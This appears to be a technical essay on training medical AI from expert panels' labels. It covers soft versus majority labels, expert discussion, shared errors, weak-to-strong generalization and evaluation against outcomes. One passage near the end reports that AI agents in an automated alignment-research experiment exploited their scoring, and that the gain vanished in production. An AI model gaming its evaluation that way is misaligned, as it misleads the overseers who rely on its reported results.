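Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) compared soft labels with majority labels in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, using the verdicts of practising pathologists. In Gleason grading, pathologists judge how aggressive a prostate cancer is from the shape and arrangement of its glands. The patterns now in use run from 3, the least aggressive, to 5, the most aggressive.

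An international team of 54 pathologists, with a median of 15 years' experience, marked up 1,015 tissue images, with three pathologists assigned to each image. They outlined regions and chose a description for each, such as poorly formed glands. The researchers grouped these descriptions into broader features, each of which belongs to one Gleason pattern. They then trained networks to label every pixel, either with the features or directly with the patterns.

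The researchers used the three pathologists' choices to give each pixel a soft label and a majority label. When all three chose differently, they left the pixel out of training on majority labels. This excluded 13.6% of the tissue pixels when training on features, but only 2.5% when training on patterns.

The researchers scored the networks with the Dice score, which measures how well a predicted region overlaps the reference region:

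Dice = 2 × shared area / (predicted area + reference area)

The macro Dice score is the average over all classes, so a rare pattern counts as much as a common one. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the reference, which was the pathologists' majority label. Pixels without a majority didn't count.

With cross-entropy as the loss, networks that learned features reached a macro Dice of 0.625 on the Gleason patterns when trained on soft labels and 0.168 when trained on majority labels. When the networks learned the patterns directly, the two kinds of label performed about equally well. The study's best-known figures, 0.713 and 0.691, compare networks trained on features with networks trained directly on patterns, rather than soft labels with majority labels.

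The gap between 0.625 and 0.168 is suspiciously large. A network that assigned every pixel to the same class, and was right for half of them, would score 0.667 on that class and zero on the other three, an average of 0.167 across the four classes (three patterns and benign tissue). The majority-trained networks may therefore barely distinguish the patterns, which could be a failure of training rather than a typical result of voting. On the features, the same networks scored only slightly worse than those trained on soft labels.

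The difference between features and patterns fits the theory better than the size of the gap does. The pathologists mostly agreed on the patterns, so the soft and majority labels were nearly the same. They may have agreed partly because they had seen an earlier Gleason grade for each image. They disagreed much more on the features. For the four features with the least agreement, 88% to 95% of the marked pixels were marked by only one of the three pathologists. A majority vote deletes almost all of those pixels from the training data.

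One of these features is comedonecrosis, an area of dead cells inside a tumour, which pathologists need to report because it affects the patient's risk. The soft-label networks gave it some probability but always ranked another feature higher, so a display that showed only the top answer for each pixel would never show it. Doctors would need to see the probabilities to benefit from the minority opinion that soft labels preserved.

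The study also tried a version of the Dice score as a training loss for soft labels. Whether such a loss rewards overconfidence depends on its formula. Suppose two of three pathologists choose a feature on every pixel, so the target is 0.67 throughout. If the formula adds the target and the output in its denominator, a model that outputs 0.67 scores 0.67, while one that outputs 1 scores 0.80. If the formula adds their squares instead, the score is highest when the output equals the target. A developer who wants to reproduce the pathologists' shares should check which formula the loss uses before replacing cross-entropy.

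### Consensus and majority labels for dividing cells

Another comparison of label types found no difference. Pathologists count mitotic figures, or dividing cells, to judge how fast a tumour is growing. Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer*, labelled nearly 14,000 of them on 21 slides from dogs. When two pathologists disagreed about a cell, they agreed on a label in one version of the dataset, and a third pathologist cast the deciding vote in the other.

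Detection models reached an F1 of 0.790 with the consensus labels and 0.791 with the majority labels. This was a weak test because the two sets of labels were almost identical. The total number of mitotic figures differed by only 30, and the two pathologists disagreed on 3% of the cells in the first round of labelling. Each model was also tested against its own kind of label, so the two scores were not measured against a common standard.

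Finding overlooked cells seems to have mattered more than how the pathologists settled disputes. Experts can vote on or discuss a cell only after someone has pointed it out. The researchers trained a model on the first set of labels, used it to search the slides for candidates the first pathologist had missed, and had the experts judge what it found. This raised the number of mitotic figures by 6%. The detection model's F1 rose from 0.707 to 0.785, although part of the rise may reflect better test labels.

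### Ranked diagnoses in dermatology

A photograph of a rash often fits several diseases, so dermatologists who label such images may list possible diagnoses with the most likely first. The developer then has to merge the lists, and different merging rules can produce different answers.

Suppose two dermatologists list eczema first and psoriasis second, and a third lists only psoriasis. If the developer counts only first choices, eczema wins by two votes to one. The developer could instead divide each dermatologist's single vote among the diagnoses listed, with a second choice worth half as much as a first. Eczema then gets 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33 votes, and psoriasis wins with 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 1.67. A model that answers eczema is right under the first rule but wrong under the second. If the developer accepts any diagnosis that appears on at least one list, both answers are right.

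*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) reports a model's accuracy against a merged list of diagnoses from three dermatologists, and how often the model agreed with at least one of them. The second measure is more lenient, so it isn't comparable with a score against a vote.

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, argue that an evaluation which treats the experts' merged answer as certain can overestimate how well a system will perform. They distinguish annotation uncertainty, which comes from unreliable labels, from inherent uncertainty, which arises when the available information can't settle the diagnosis. Asking more dermatologists can reduce annotation uncertainty, but to get information that the photograph doesn't contain, the developer would need a biopsy or another test.

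Uncertain labels can also hide skill. If 95% of dermatologists would diagnose eczema, a new dermatologist matches the majority 95% of the time, while a coin flip between eczema and psoriasis matches it 50% of the time. If only 52% would, the new dermatologist matches the majority 52% of the time, barely more often than the coin flip. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point generally and warns that there may be no difference between an expert and a random labeller when the answers are highly uncertain. A model's low score on such cases is therefore poor evidence that it knows less than a doctor.

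Comparing a model with a doctor also requires the individual verdicts. If the doctor's opinion is part of the answer key, the doctor has an advantage. It is fairer to leave one dermatologist out, build the key from the others' verdicts, and score both the model and that dermatologist against it. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with a public collection in which three dermatologists had each given up to three diagnoses.

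The researchers started with 318 cases that all three dermatologists had found clear enough to judge. The public release does not list each dermatologist's diagnoses separately, so the researchers had to reconstruct them, and only 78 cases were usable. Those cases had more diagnoses and lower confidence than the 240 excluded, so the results describe an unusually difficult sample.

### What discussion adds

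In their discussions, the retina specialists re-examined the images they had disagreed on and settled what the grades meant. For example, some of them had been referring patients with fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, while the study's protocol set the limit at one. Collecting more votes would not have revealed this difference in criteria. The specialists said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice, so a model that matches their consensus may disagree with doctors in ordinary clinics.

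Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, measured whether discussion makes labels more reproducible. Two separate panels of three radiologists read the same 1,100 chest X-rays. The radiologists first worked alone, then exchanged written comments within their panel on the images they disagreed on. The table shows how well the two panels' labels agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The "any reader" column counts a finding as present if at least one radiologist on the panel reported it.

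| Finding | Single readers | Majority | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Discussion clearly beat the majority vote on fractures and fluid in the lungs, but made little difference or did slightly worse on the other findings. This seems to depend largely on why the radiologists disagree. They disagree about fractures mainly because some of them overlook a faint one, and they usually accept it once a colleague points it out. Counting a fracture whenever anyone reports it works as well as discussing it. Fluid in the lungs is a question of degree, so the radiologists have to agree on how much is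 enough. For nodules, where a small shadow on an X-ray can be impossible to interpret, Duggan and colleagues suggest that another kind of scan may help more.

Agreement between panels doesn't prove that either is right. Discussion also moves a panel's members closer to agreement with each other, but not necessarily with anyone else. After discussion, the second panel still reported between 25 and 66 more positive images than the first for every finding except fractures. On one possible collapsed lung, each panel resolved its members' disagreement, but the two panels reached opposite conclusions.

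### Deference, cost and shared mistakes

A discussion can also make labels worse if the most senior or most forceful person wins regardless of the evidence. In the running example, a majority of the five experts is right 83.7% of the time. At least one expert is right on 99.8% of cases, so the panel could reach that accuracy if the person with the right answer always persuaded the others. If everyone instead defers to one senior colleague who is no better than the rest, the adjudicated label is right only 70% of the time.

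Duggan and colleagues tried to prevent deference by hiding the radiologists' identities from one another. In one case, a single radiologist measured the width of the heart and convinced the two who had called it normal. The study didn't compare anonymous discussion with open discussion, so the effect of anonymity is unknown. Anonymity is easy to arrange when radiologists comment in writing, which also lets them work at different times.

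But discussion takes a lot of expert time. With two rounds, the three radiologists could make up to nine readings of a contested image instead of three. Two rounds settled 88% of the disagreements, so later rounds add work for less benefit. Krause and colleagues limited the work by adjudicating only their tuning and test images, a tiny fraction of the number they used for training.

A panel that discusses only the cases on which it disagrees can't correct a mistake that all its members make. In the version of the running example where something misleads all five experts on a tenth of cases, they give the same wrong answer on those cases and so never discuss them. The adjudicated labels can then be right on at most 89.8% of cases, however well the discussions go. To find such mistakes, the panel would also have to review a sample of its unanimous verdicts, preferably with new evidence or with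 a doctor from outside the group.

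## Which targets hold a model at the level of its panel

When every doctor on a panel makes the same mistake, a model learns that mistake whether it is trained on majority labels, soft labels or the full distribution of verdicts. Mistakes that differ from one doctor to the next do less harm, because a model can average them out over many cases. A model can therefore become more accurate than the experts who labelled its training data, but the errors they share limit how accurate it can become.

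### The expert, the majority and the shared errors

In one version of the running example, something misleads all five experts into the same wrong answer on a tenth of cases. On the rest, each expert is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A single expert is right on 0.9 × 70% = 63% of all cases, and the majority of five is right on 0.9 × 83.7% = 75%. A model that learns from many similar cases can reach 90%.

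The model can beat the majority because it learns from more than five votes. Suppose 20 ordinary scans look alike and all show a tumour. If each has five verdicts, the model trains on 100 verdicts, of which about 70 are yes. A single panel gets such a scan wrong 16% of the time, but the chance that most of the 100 verdicts are wrong is below one in 10,000.

Whether the model stops at 90% accuracy depends on what misleads the experts. Suppose they always mistake a dust spot on the lens for a lesion, and a tenth of scans have such a spot. The dust is visible in the image, so the model learns to call those scans diseased and gets them all wrong.

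Now suppose a false note in the patient's file misleads the experts, while the model gets only the scan. The misled verdicts then fall at random among scans that look alike. For every kind of scan, 63% of verdicts are still right, so with enough cases the model can learn the right answer for each kind. An error that the model can't predict from its input acts as noise, even if all five experts share it.

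Both calculations assume that scans which look alike have the same right answer. Where they don't, no label can get the model to 100%.

### Sampling an answer or taking the top one

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model trained to imitate a group of experts can outperform the best of them. The theory assumes that every expert judges the same cases equally often and that the model has enough data to reproduce the experts' average distribution exactly. The model answers each case by drawing at random from that distribution, much as a language model draws its next word.

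Such a model can't beat the best expert. Drawing from the average distribution is equivalent to picking one of the *k* experts at random and giving that person's answer, so the model's accuracy is the average of theirs:

model's accuracy = (accuracy of expert 1 + … + accuracy of expert *k*) / *k* ≤ accuracy of the best expert

If three experts are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time, which is their average. More training data doesn't help, because the model already matches the experts perfectly.

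The argument fails if the model always gives its most likely answer, since picking the largest probability is not a form of averaging. On an ordinary case in the running example, the model puts 70% on the right answer, so a random draw is right 70% of the time, while the top answer is always right. Taking the top answer amounts to a majority vote among all the experts whose verdicts shaped the model's output for that kind of case.

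Lowering the temperature gradually moves the model from the first method to the second. The table shows how often the model is right in the dust-spot example.

| Temperature | Ordinary cases | Cases that mislead everyone | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 0% | 87% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

A model trained to reproduce the full distribution of verdicts can show users how the panel would split and also give the answer that most experts favour. Its accuracy falls to that of an average expert only if its developer lets it answer by drawing at random from that distribution.

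Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model trained on a single expert can outperform that expert if the expert's errors are random. Suppose a doctor gives the right answer most of the time and otherwise picks at random. A model that imitates this doctor but always gives its most likely answer beats the doctor, because the random picks are spread across the possible answers and no wrong answer becomes the most likely.

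### The chess test

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models to predict the next character in text records of chess games from the website Lichess. The training text included no pictures of the board or list of rules. Each model was trained only on games between players below a certain rating, a number that estimates playing strength from results. The researchers then measured each model's own rating over 300 games against a chess program set to three levels.

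At near-zero temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper also gives a figure of about 1450 for the first. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to take about 95% of the game points. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that limit.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Going from temperature 1 to near zero raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The researchers think this is because weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. Each bad move therefore gets only a little probability, so at a low temperature the model almost never plays it.

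They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. For about 3,000 common positions in each dataset, they measured how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves. The spread was widest in the dataset of players rated up to 1000 and narrowest in the one that went up to 1500. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes. If players rated 1500 tend to overlook the same things, a vote among them can't produce the play of someone rated 2000.

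Three models are weak evidence for this. None of them was rated much above 1500, so the limit could also lie in the network, which is small and plays without seeing the board. An artificial test in the same paper gives better support. Five simulated experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule, so their errors were systematic. When their rules differed enough, a model trained on all five beat the best of them at a low temperature. A model can therefore gain from experts who are consistently wrong, as long as their errors differ enough.

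The result is narrower than the title *Transcendence* suggests. The researchers stress that the method removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert would think of.

### Experts who know different things

The proof that a sampling model can't beat the best expert assumes that all the experts judge the same cases. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and describes three ways for a model to outperform its sources. In skill denoising, the experts' scattered errors cancel out, as in chess. In skill selection, each expert mostly answers questions in their own field. In skill generalisation, the model combines facts that no single expert knows all of.

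They tested all three with invented facts, such as the occupation of a fictional person, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts, and a language model learned from the sentences the experts wrote.

In the denoising test, each expert had only 20% of the facts right, and the wrong answers were random. A model trained on 100 such experts got more than 80% of the facts right when it gave its top answer, but at temperature 1 its accuracy was close to that of a single expert. The top answer can be right even when most experts are wrong because the questions are open-ended. If 20 of 100 experts name the right person and the other 80 scatter over 50 wrong names, no wrong name gets more than a few votes. On a yes/no question, those 80 would all give the same wrong answer, and the model would learn it.

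The selection test dealt with errors that experts share. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in a few fields. When experts wrote mostly about what they knew, a model trained on the writing of enough experts came close to perfect accuracy. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other fields.

Suppose a heart specialist and a lung specialist are each right 90% of the time in their own field and always wrong in the other, where they hold a common misconception. With equal numbers of heart and lung cases, each is right 45% of the time overall. If both judge every case, only 45% of the verdicts on any case are right, so the model's top answer is wrong on every case. If instead 80% of the verdicts in each field come from its specialist, 72% of them are right, and the top answer is right on every case. Even an answer drawn at random from the model's distribution is then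 right 72% of the time, compared with 45% for each specialist.

None of the three targets can make up for assigning cases to the wrong experts. If four generalists with the same misconception outvote a specialist on every case in her field, the majority label is wrong and the vote share for the right answer is 20%. The developer can identify the specialist only by recording which expert gave each verdict and learning, perhaps from outcomes, whom to trust on which cases.

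The generalisation test required the model to link two facts known to different experts, such as a person's birthplace and that place's official language. The model had seen 80,000 linked facts, each known to one expert. It got 34% of the links between experts right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names occur together. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. When the researchers had the model write out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. No vote could have produced these answers, because nobody on the panel knew them. However, the test contained no wrong facts and provides little evidence about experts who disagree about the same scan.

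### When the targets favour different answers

If the experts vote independently and all have the same probability of saying yes to a certain kind of case, the three targets lead to the same top answer, which is yes if that probability is above 50% and no if it is below.

Soft labels and majority labels can lead to different answers when experts have different habits. Suppose that, on some kind of scan, one expert always says yes and the other two each say yes 28% of the time, independently. The average vote share for yes is (100% + 28% + 28%) / 3 = 52%. The majority says yes only when at least one of the other two does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.72² = 48%. A model trained on soft labels therefore answers yes, and one trained on majority labels answers no.

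The votes don't show which model is right. If the first expert says yes to everything, that vote carries no information and the other two lean towards no, so majority labels give the better answer. But if the first expert is the only one trained to see a faint sign of disease, soft labels do better because they give weight to that expert's consistent votes.

A model with a separate output for each expert learns 100%, 28% and 28%, so the developer can still choose how to combine them. Averaging the outputs gives yes, while counting how many exceed one half gives no. With outcome labels for a few dozen such scans, the developer could also check whether the first expert is reliable.

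### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The calculations so far assume that the model learns only from the panel's verdicts. But large language models have already learned a lot before anyone trains them on labels, so they may avoid even the errors that the experts share. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2023) studied this by training a large language model on a much smaller model's answers to a set of questions, then checking whether the larger model copied the smaller one's mistakes.

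They measured the result by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on true answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the same student trained on true answers 80%, the gap recovered is 50%.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
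| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The students almost always beat their supervisors, but they also copied some of the supervisors' errors. If a supervisor is right on 60% of yes/no questions, a student that answered every question correctly would agree with it on exactly 60% of them. The real students' rate of agreement was often noticeably higher than their supervisors' accuracy. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data.

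Burns and colleagues also tested which errors a student copies. They used a language model to turn science questions into lists of numbers, or features, and trained simple classifiers on them. The supervisor saw only some of the features while the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce every mistake the supervisor made. It did so, and ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with true answers, flipping a random share of them equal to the supervisor's error rate. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

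In the third version, the researchers combined the two by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. As the dust-spot example predicts, the student had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. A developer who adds experts to a panel or pools more cases removes the same kind of random error.

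In another test, the team flipped the labels of the longest questions without raising the overall error rate. Students learned this simple pattern much faster than they learned a small model's own mistakes. Label accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn. A panel that errs at random on 20% of cases may produce a better model than one that errs on 10% for a reason visible in the input.

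### Ways to copy fewer errors

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theory for how a student can beat its supervisor. The student may be able to represent more than the supervisor can, its training may restrain it more strongly, or its developer may stop training before the student learns the supervisor's errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small image network and found that the third explanation applies when data are plentiful. The student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo the benefit.

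Stopping training early is hard to do well without true answers. On the language questions, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment, as judged by the true answers, would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Choosing the moment with the supervisor's labels recovered only about five points more.

The researchers had more success when they changed the loss. The new loss still penalised the student for differing from the supervisor's labels, but it also rewarded confidence in the student's own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method depends on the student having already learned the subject. If a network has never learned to tell dust from a lesion, rewarding its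 confidence will only make it more confident in the panel's mistake. The researchers also warn that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's errors were for these students.

Using several supervisors doesn't solve the problem if they share a mistake. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows theoretically that a linear student learning to predict a number copies whatever part of its supervisors' error it can represent and drops the rest. A student that can only draw straight lines, for example, will copy the tilt of a supervisor's curve and ignore its wiggles. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with the first set and 6 with the second. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar result for linear regression, with teacher errors passing one for one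 into everything the student learns.

Li and Cai also show that comparing the supervisors with one another can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose two doctors measure a tumour at 12 and 14 millimetres. Their errors are −1 and +1 if it is really 13 millimetres, but +2 and +4 if it is really 10. The measurements are the same in both cases, and measuring more scans wouldn't help. Telling the cases apart requires some true answers. In this theory, the number of true answers needed to choose good weights for the supervisors grows with the number of supervisors, not with the size of the student. But if every supervisor's measurement is 3 millimetres too large, any weighted average of them will be too.

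Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used true answers to decide which labels to keep. They trained a small network on multiple-choice questions with known answers to predict whether each of the supervisor's answers was right, based on the supervisor's internal activations. They then applied the network to other question sets and trained students only on the labels it rated most trustworthy. The table shows the accuracy of two students, averaged over five sets. The first student's supervisor answered 43% of the questions correctly, and the second's answered 53%.

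| Student's training labels | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Supervisor's labels, chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Labels on which two weak supervisors agreed | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Most trusted labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True answers | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Filtering by trust did about as well as training on true answers. About 98% of the labels it kept were right, so the students learned from a nearly clean set. Filtering by agreement between two supervisors did much worse, and for the second student it was worse than choosing labels at random. Both students were far better than their supervisors before any training, which is seldom true of a network that learns to read scans from a panel's verdicts.

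A developer with a panel could do something similar by training a filter on cases with known outcomes to predict when the majority is right. Those cases would have to be closely related to the ones the filter will be used on, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their filter worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

Another approach is to describe the supervisor's bias to the model during training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) gave a language model simple sums with a proposed answer and rewarded it for agreeing, even when the answer was wrong. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who was not swayed at all, a description that had not appeared in training.

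The model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. Random descriptions gave 47.6%, so the content of the descriptions mattered. However, the method worked in only six of nine runs, and it can't correct a panel's unnoticed mistakes because someone has to know about a bias before they can describe it.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which AI agents, copies of its model Claude, looked for better training methods. Two human researchers first recovered 23% of the gap between two small language models in seven days. The agents then worked for another five days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents could submit their work to an evaluation server, and the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tried it in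 production. Anthropic also reports that some agents exploited the scoring in unexpected ways. A score based on true answers is itself a form of supervision, so the 97% is weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with a panel's labels alone.

### Training on outcomes instead of verdicts

Outcome labels avoid the panel's errors because they don't depend on anyone's reading of the case. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, used such labels for knee arthritis. Radiologists grade the disease from X-rays with a standard scale, and Black patients often report more pain than their grades predict. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the scale misses.

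The researchers trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grades left out. Training a network to predict the grades would not have rewarded it for using that information, whether the labels were majority votes, vote shares or single verdicts. The network accounted for less of the gap when the researchers trained it on a less diverse group of patients.

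Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues (2023) did the same for lung cancer with *Sybil*, a network trained to predict from chest scans whether a patient would be diagnosed with the disease within six years. On held-out scans from the same screening trial, it reached an AUC of 0.92 for cancers found within one year. Radiologists marked visible tumours to help the network locate them, but the training target was the later diagnosis.

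Outcomes are usually scarce, and simply adding a few to a large set of panel labels may change nothing. Suppose a developer has 10,000 scans with panel labels, and the labels are wrong for all 1,000 scans with dust spots. The developer then obtains outcomes for another 300 scans, about 30 of which have dust spots. For scans with dust spots, the training set now has 1,000 wrong labels and about 30 right ones, so the model still gives the wrong answer on them.

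To change it, each outcome would have to count more than 33 times as much as a panel label. The developer could instead train first on the panel's labels, which teach the network what scans look like and which features matter, and then on the outcomes, which can correct its answers. With only 30 dusty scans, the network might memorise them instead of learning what dust looks like, so the developer should keep some outcomes for testing.

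An outcome can also be biased. Reported pain depends on mood and medication as well as the knee, and a cancer that nobody tested for is recorded as no cancer. If these errors are unrelated to anything in the image, the model averages them out, as it does with an expert's slips. If they are related, for example because doctors order fewer tests for some groups of patients, the model learns them as it learns the dust spots.

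### Measuring a model that beats its panel

A model that has outgrown its panel will look worse than it is if the developer tests it against the panel's labels. Suppose a model is right on 95% of yes/no cases and the majority of five on 83.7%, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.837 + 0.05 × 0.163 = 0.803

The model therefore scores 80% when measured against the panel. An exact copy of the panel's majority scores 100%, although it is wrong more than three times as often as the model. The next table gives the same calculation for other possible test-takers, using the original running example without shared errors.

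| Who takes the test | Really right | Agrees with the panel's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the panel's majority | 83.7% | 100% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 83.7% |
| Model with independent errors | 95% | 80.3% |
| One of the panel's five experts | 70% | 74.6% |
| Majority of a second panel of five | 83.7% | 72.7% |

The single expert scores higher than the whole second panel because that expert's own vote helped decide the majority. Even the perfect model can't score above 83.7%, and a model that improves from 90% to 95% gains only 3.4 points on this test.

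Shared errors make the ranking worse. In the dust-spot example, the majority is right on 75% of cases, so a perfect model scores 75%. A model that has learned the panel's mistake of reading dust as disease is right on 90% of cases. It agrees with the panel on 83.7% of the ordinary scans and on all the dusty ones, so it scores 0.9 × 83.7% + 10% ≈ 85%. The worse model therefore scores ten points higher, and a developer choosing by score would pick it.

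High agreement with the panel can be a sign that a model shares the panel's mistakes. On yes/no cases, a model whose errors are unrelated to the panel's can't agree with the majority more often than the majority is right. If the majority is right on 75% of cases and the model agrees with it on 85%, the model must share some of the majority's mistakes. To check for this, the developer needs outcome labels to measure how often the majority is right.

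## Choosing a target and testing the choice

If some cases have known outcomes, a developer can choose between the three targets by training a model on each and comparing the models' predictions with those outcomes. The following example and its results are invented. A hospital has 2,000 scans, and five radiologists have each judged whether every scan shows a tumour. For 300 scans picked at random, later tests have established whether there was a tumour.

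### Deciding what the output is for

The first step is to write down how the hospital will use the output, because the use determines which score counts.

| Use | Deciding score | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| A single decision, such as whether to order a biopsy | Harm done by wrong decisions | Outcomes |
| A risk estimate, such as a 20% chance of a tumour | Log loss and calibration error | Outcomes |
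| A forecast of expert opinion, such as whether a second radiologist would disagree | Log loss | Verdicts from experts the model didn't learn from |

The developer should choose the evaluation measure before training anything. Rankings often change with the measure, so someone who chooses it afterwards can usually find one that favours the model they already prefer.

### Checking the votes against the outcomes

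In the second step, which doesn't require a model, the developer groups the 300 scans by how the panel split and counts how often the majority was wrong. The radiologists are right 70% of the time on average on these scans, and from that the developer can calculate how many majority mistakes to expect if the radiologists err independently.

| Vote | Scans | Wrong majorities expected | Wrong majorities found |
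|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 119 | 36 | 31 |
| 4–1 | 112 | 8 | 8 |
| 5–0 | 69 | 1 | 9 |

The expected numbers don't depend on how common tumours are if the radiologists are equally accurate on scans with and without a tumour. If they aren't, the developer needs separate tables for yes majorities and no majorities.

Nine unanimous mistakes where one was expected suggest a shared error, but some could also occur because some scans are harder than others. If each radiologist were right 90% of the time on half the scans and guessed on the rest, their average accuracy would still be 70%, but about 5% of unanimous votes would be wrong. That is about three of the 69, so nine would still be surprising.

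The hospital's majority is right on 252 of the 300 scans (84%), almost exactly what independent errors would give, so the overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. About 13% of unanimous votes are wrong (95% confidence interval roughly 7% to 23%). At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 60 scans on which all three targets give the same wrong answer. The developer should check whether the nine scans have something in common, such as a dust spot, before spending time on the choice of target.

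### Training on equal terms

The third step is to train a model on each of the three targets. The developer keeps the 300 scans with outcomes for testing, trains on 1,400 of the others and uses the remaining 300 for tuning. The network, starting weights and search are the same for every target. The search might cover, for example, 20 combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. The best settings may differ between targets, so tuning for one target and reusing its settings for the others would be unfair. Kohli chose the stopping point for each target by that target's own loss on the tuning cases. The developer then repeats each final run with several random starts.

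To train on the full distribution, the developer can supply one radiologist's verdict at a time or build a model with a separate output for each radiologist. Collins and colleagues tried training on one person's label at a time with their photo data. The loss against held-out vote shares was 1.29, compared with 1.33 for averaged votes, a difference within the margin of error.

### Holding out experts as well as cases

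A model can predict votes on new scans well because it has learned the habits of these five radiologists. If the hospital wants to know what other radiologists would say, the fourth step is to test the model on verdicts from radiologists who didn't contribute to its training data.

With five radiologists, the developer can train on the votes of three and test on the votes of the other two. Five rounds are enough, leaving out A and B, then B and C, C and D, D and E, and E and A, so that each radiologist is left out twice. Leaving out one radiologist at a time would use more of the votes for training, but the remaining four would tie on about a quarter of the scans.

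In each round, the developer trains the model on the three radiologists' verdicts for the 1,400 training scans and computes the log loss against the other two radiologists' verdicts for the 300 test scans. Two verdicts per scan are too few to give a useful vote share, but log loss works even with one.

The majority vote of three radiologists is less accurate than that of five, and a model trained on it makes less confident predictions. The developer should therefore use these rounds only to compare how well the models forecast expert opinion, and should retrain the models on all five radiologists' votes before scoring them against outcomes.

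### Adding cheap controls

Soft labels may perform better only because they lower the model's confidence. The fifth step is to check this with label smoothing and temperature scaling, which require no extra votes.

The smoothing should give each majority label a probability equal to the average vote share of the winning answer. On the hospital's scans, that average is 77%. Setting ε = 0.47 achieves this, while the common setting of 0.1 gives the majority label 95% and would be a weak control. If soft labels do no better than smoothing with ε = 0.47, the developer has no evidence that the votes on individual scans helped.

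Resolution is a useful score for this comparison. It measures how well a model separates items with different votes. In Kohli's test, resolution was 0.160 with majority labels, 0.161 with smoothing and 0.171 with soft labels.

The developer should also fit a temperature for every model, including the one trained on soft labels. To recalibrate to outcomes, the developer can fit the temperature on 200 of the test scans, score the other 100, and repeat with a different 100 held out until every scan has been scored once.

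### Scoring the models and the precision available

The sixth step is to score every model twice, once against outcomes and once against the held-out verdicts. Suppose the hospital gets these results.

| Model | Right on outcomes | Log loss, outcomes | Log loss, held-out verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 84% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Majority label, with temperature | 84% | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Soft label | 85% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
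| Soft label, with temperature | 85% | 0.42 | 0.63 |

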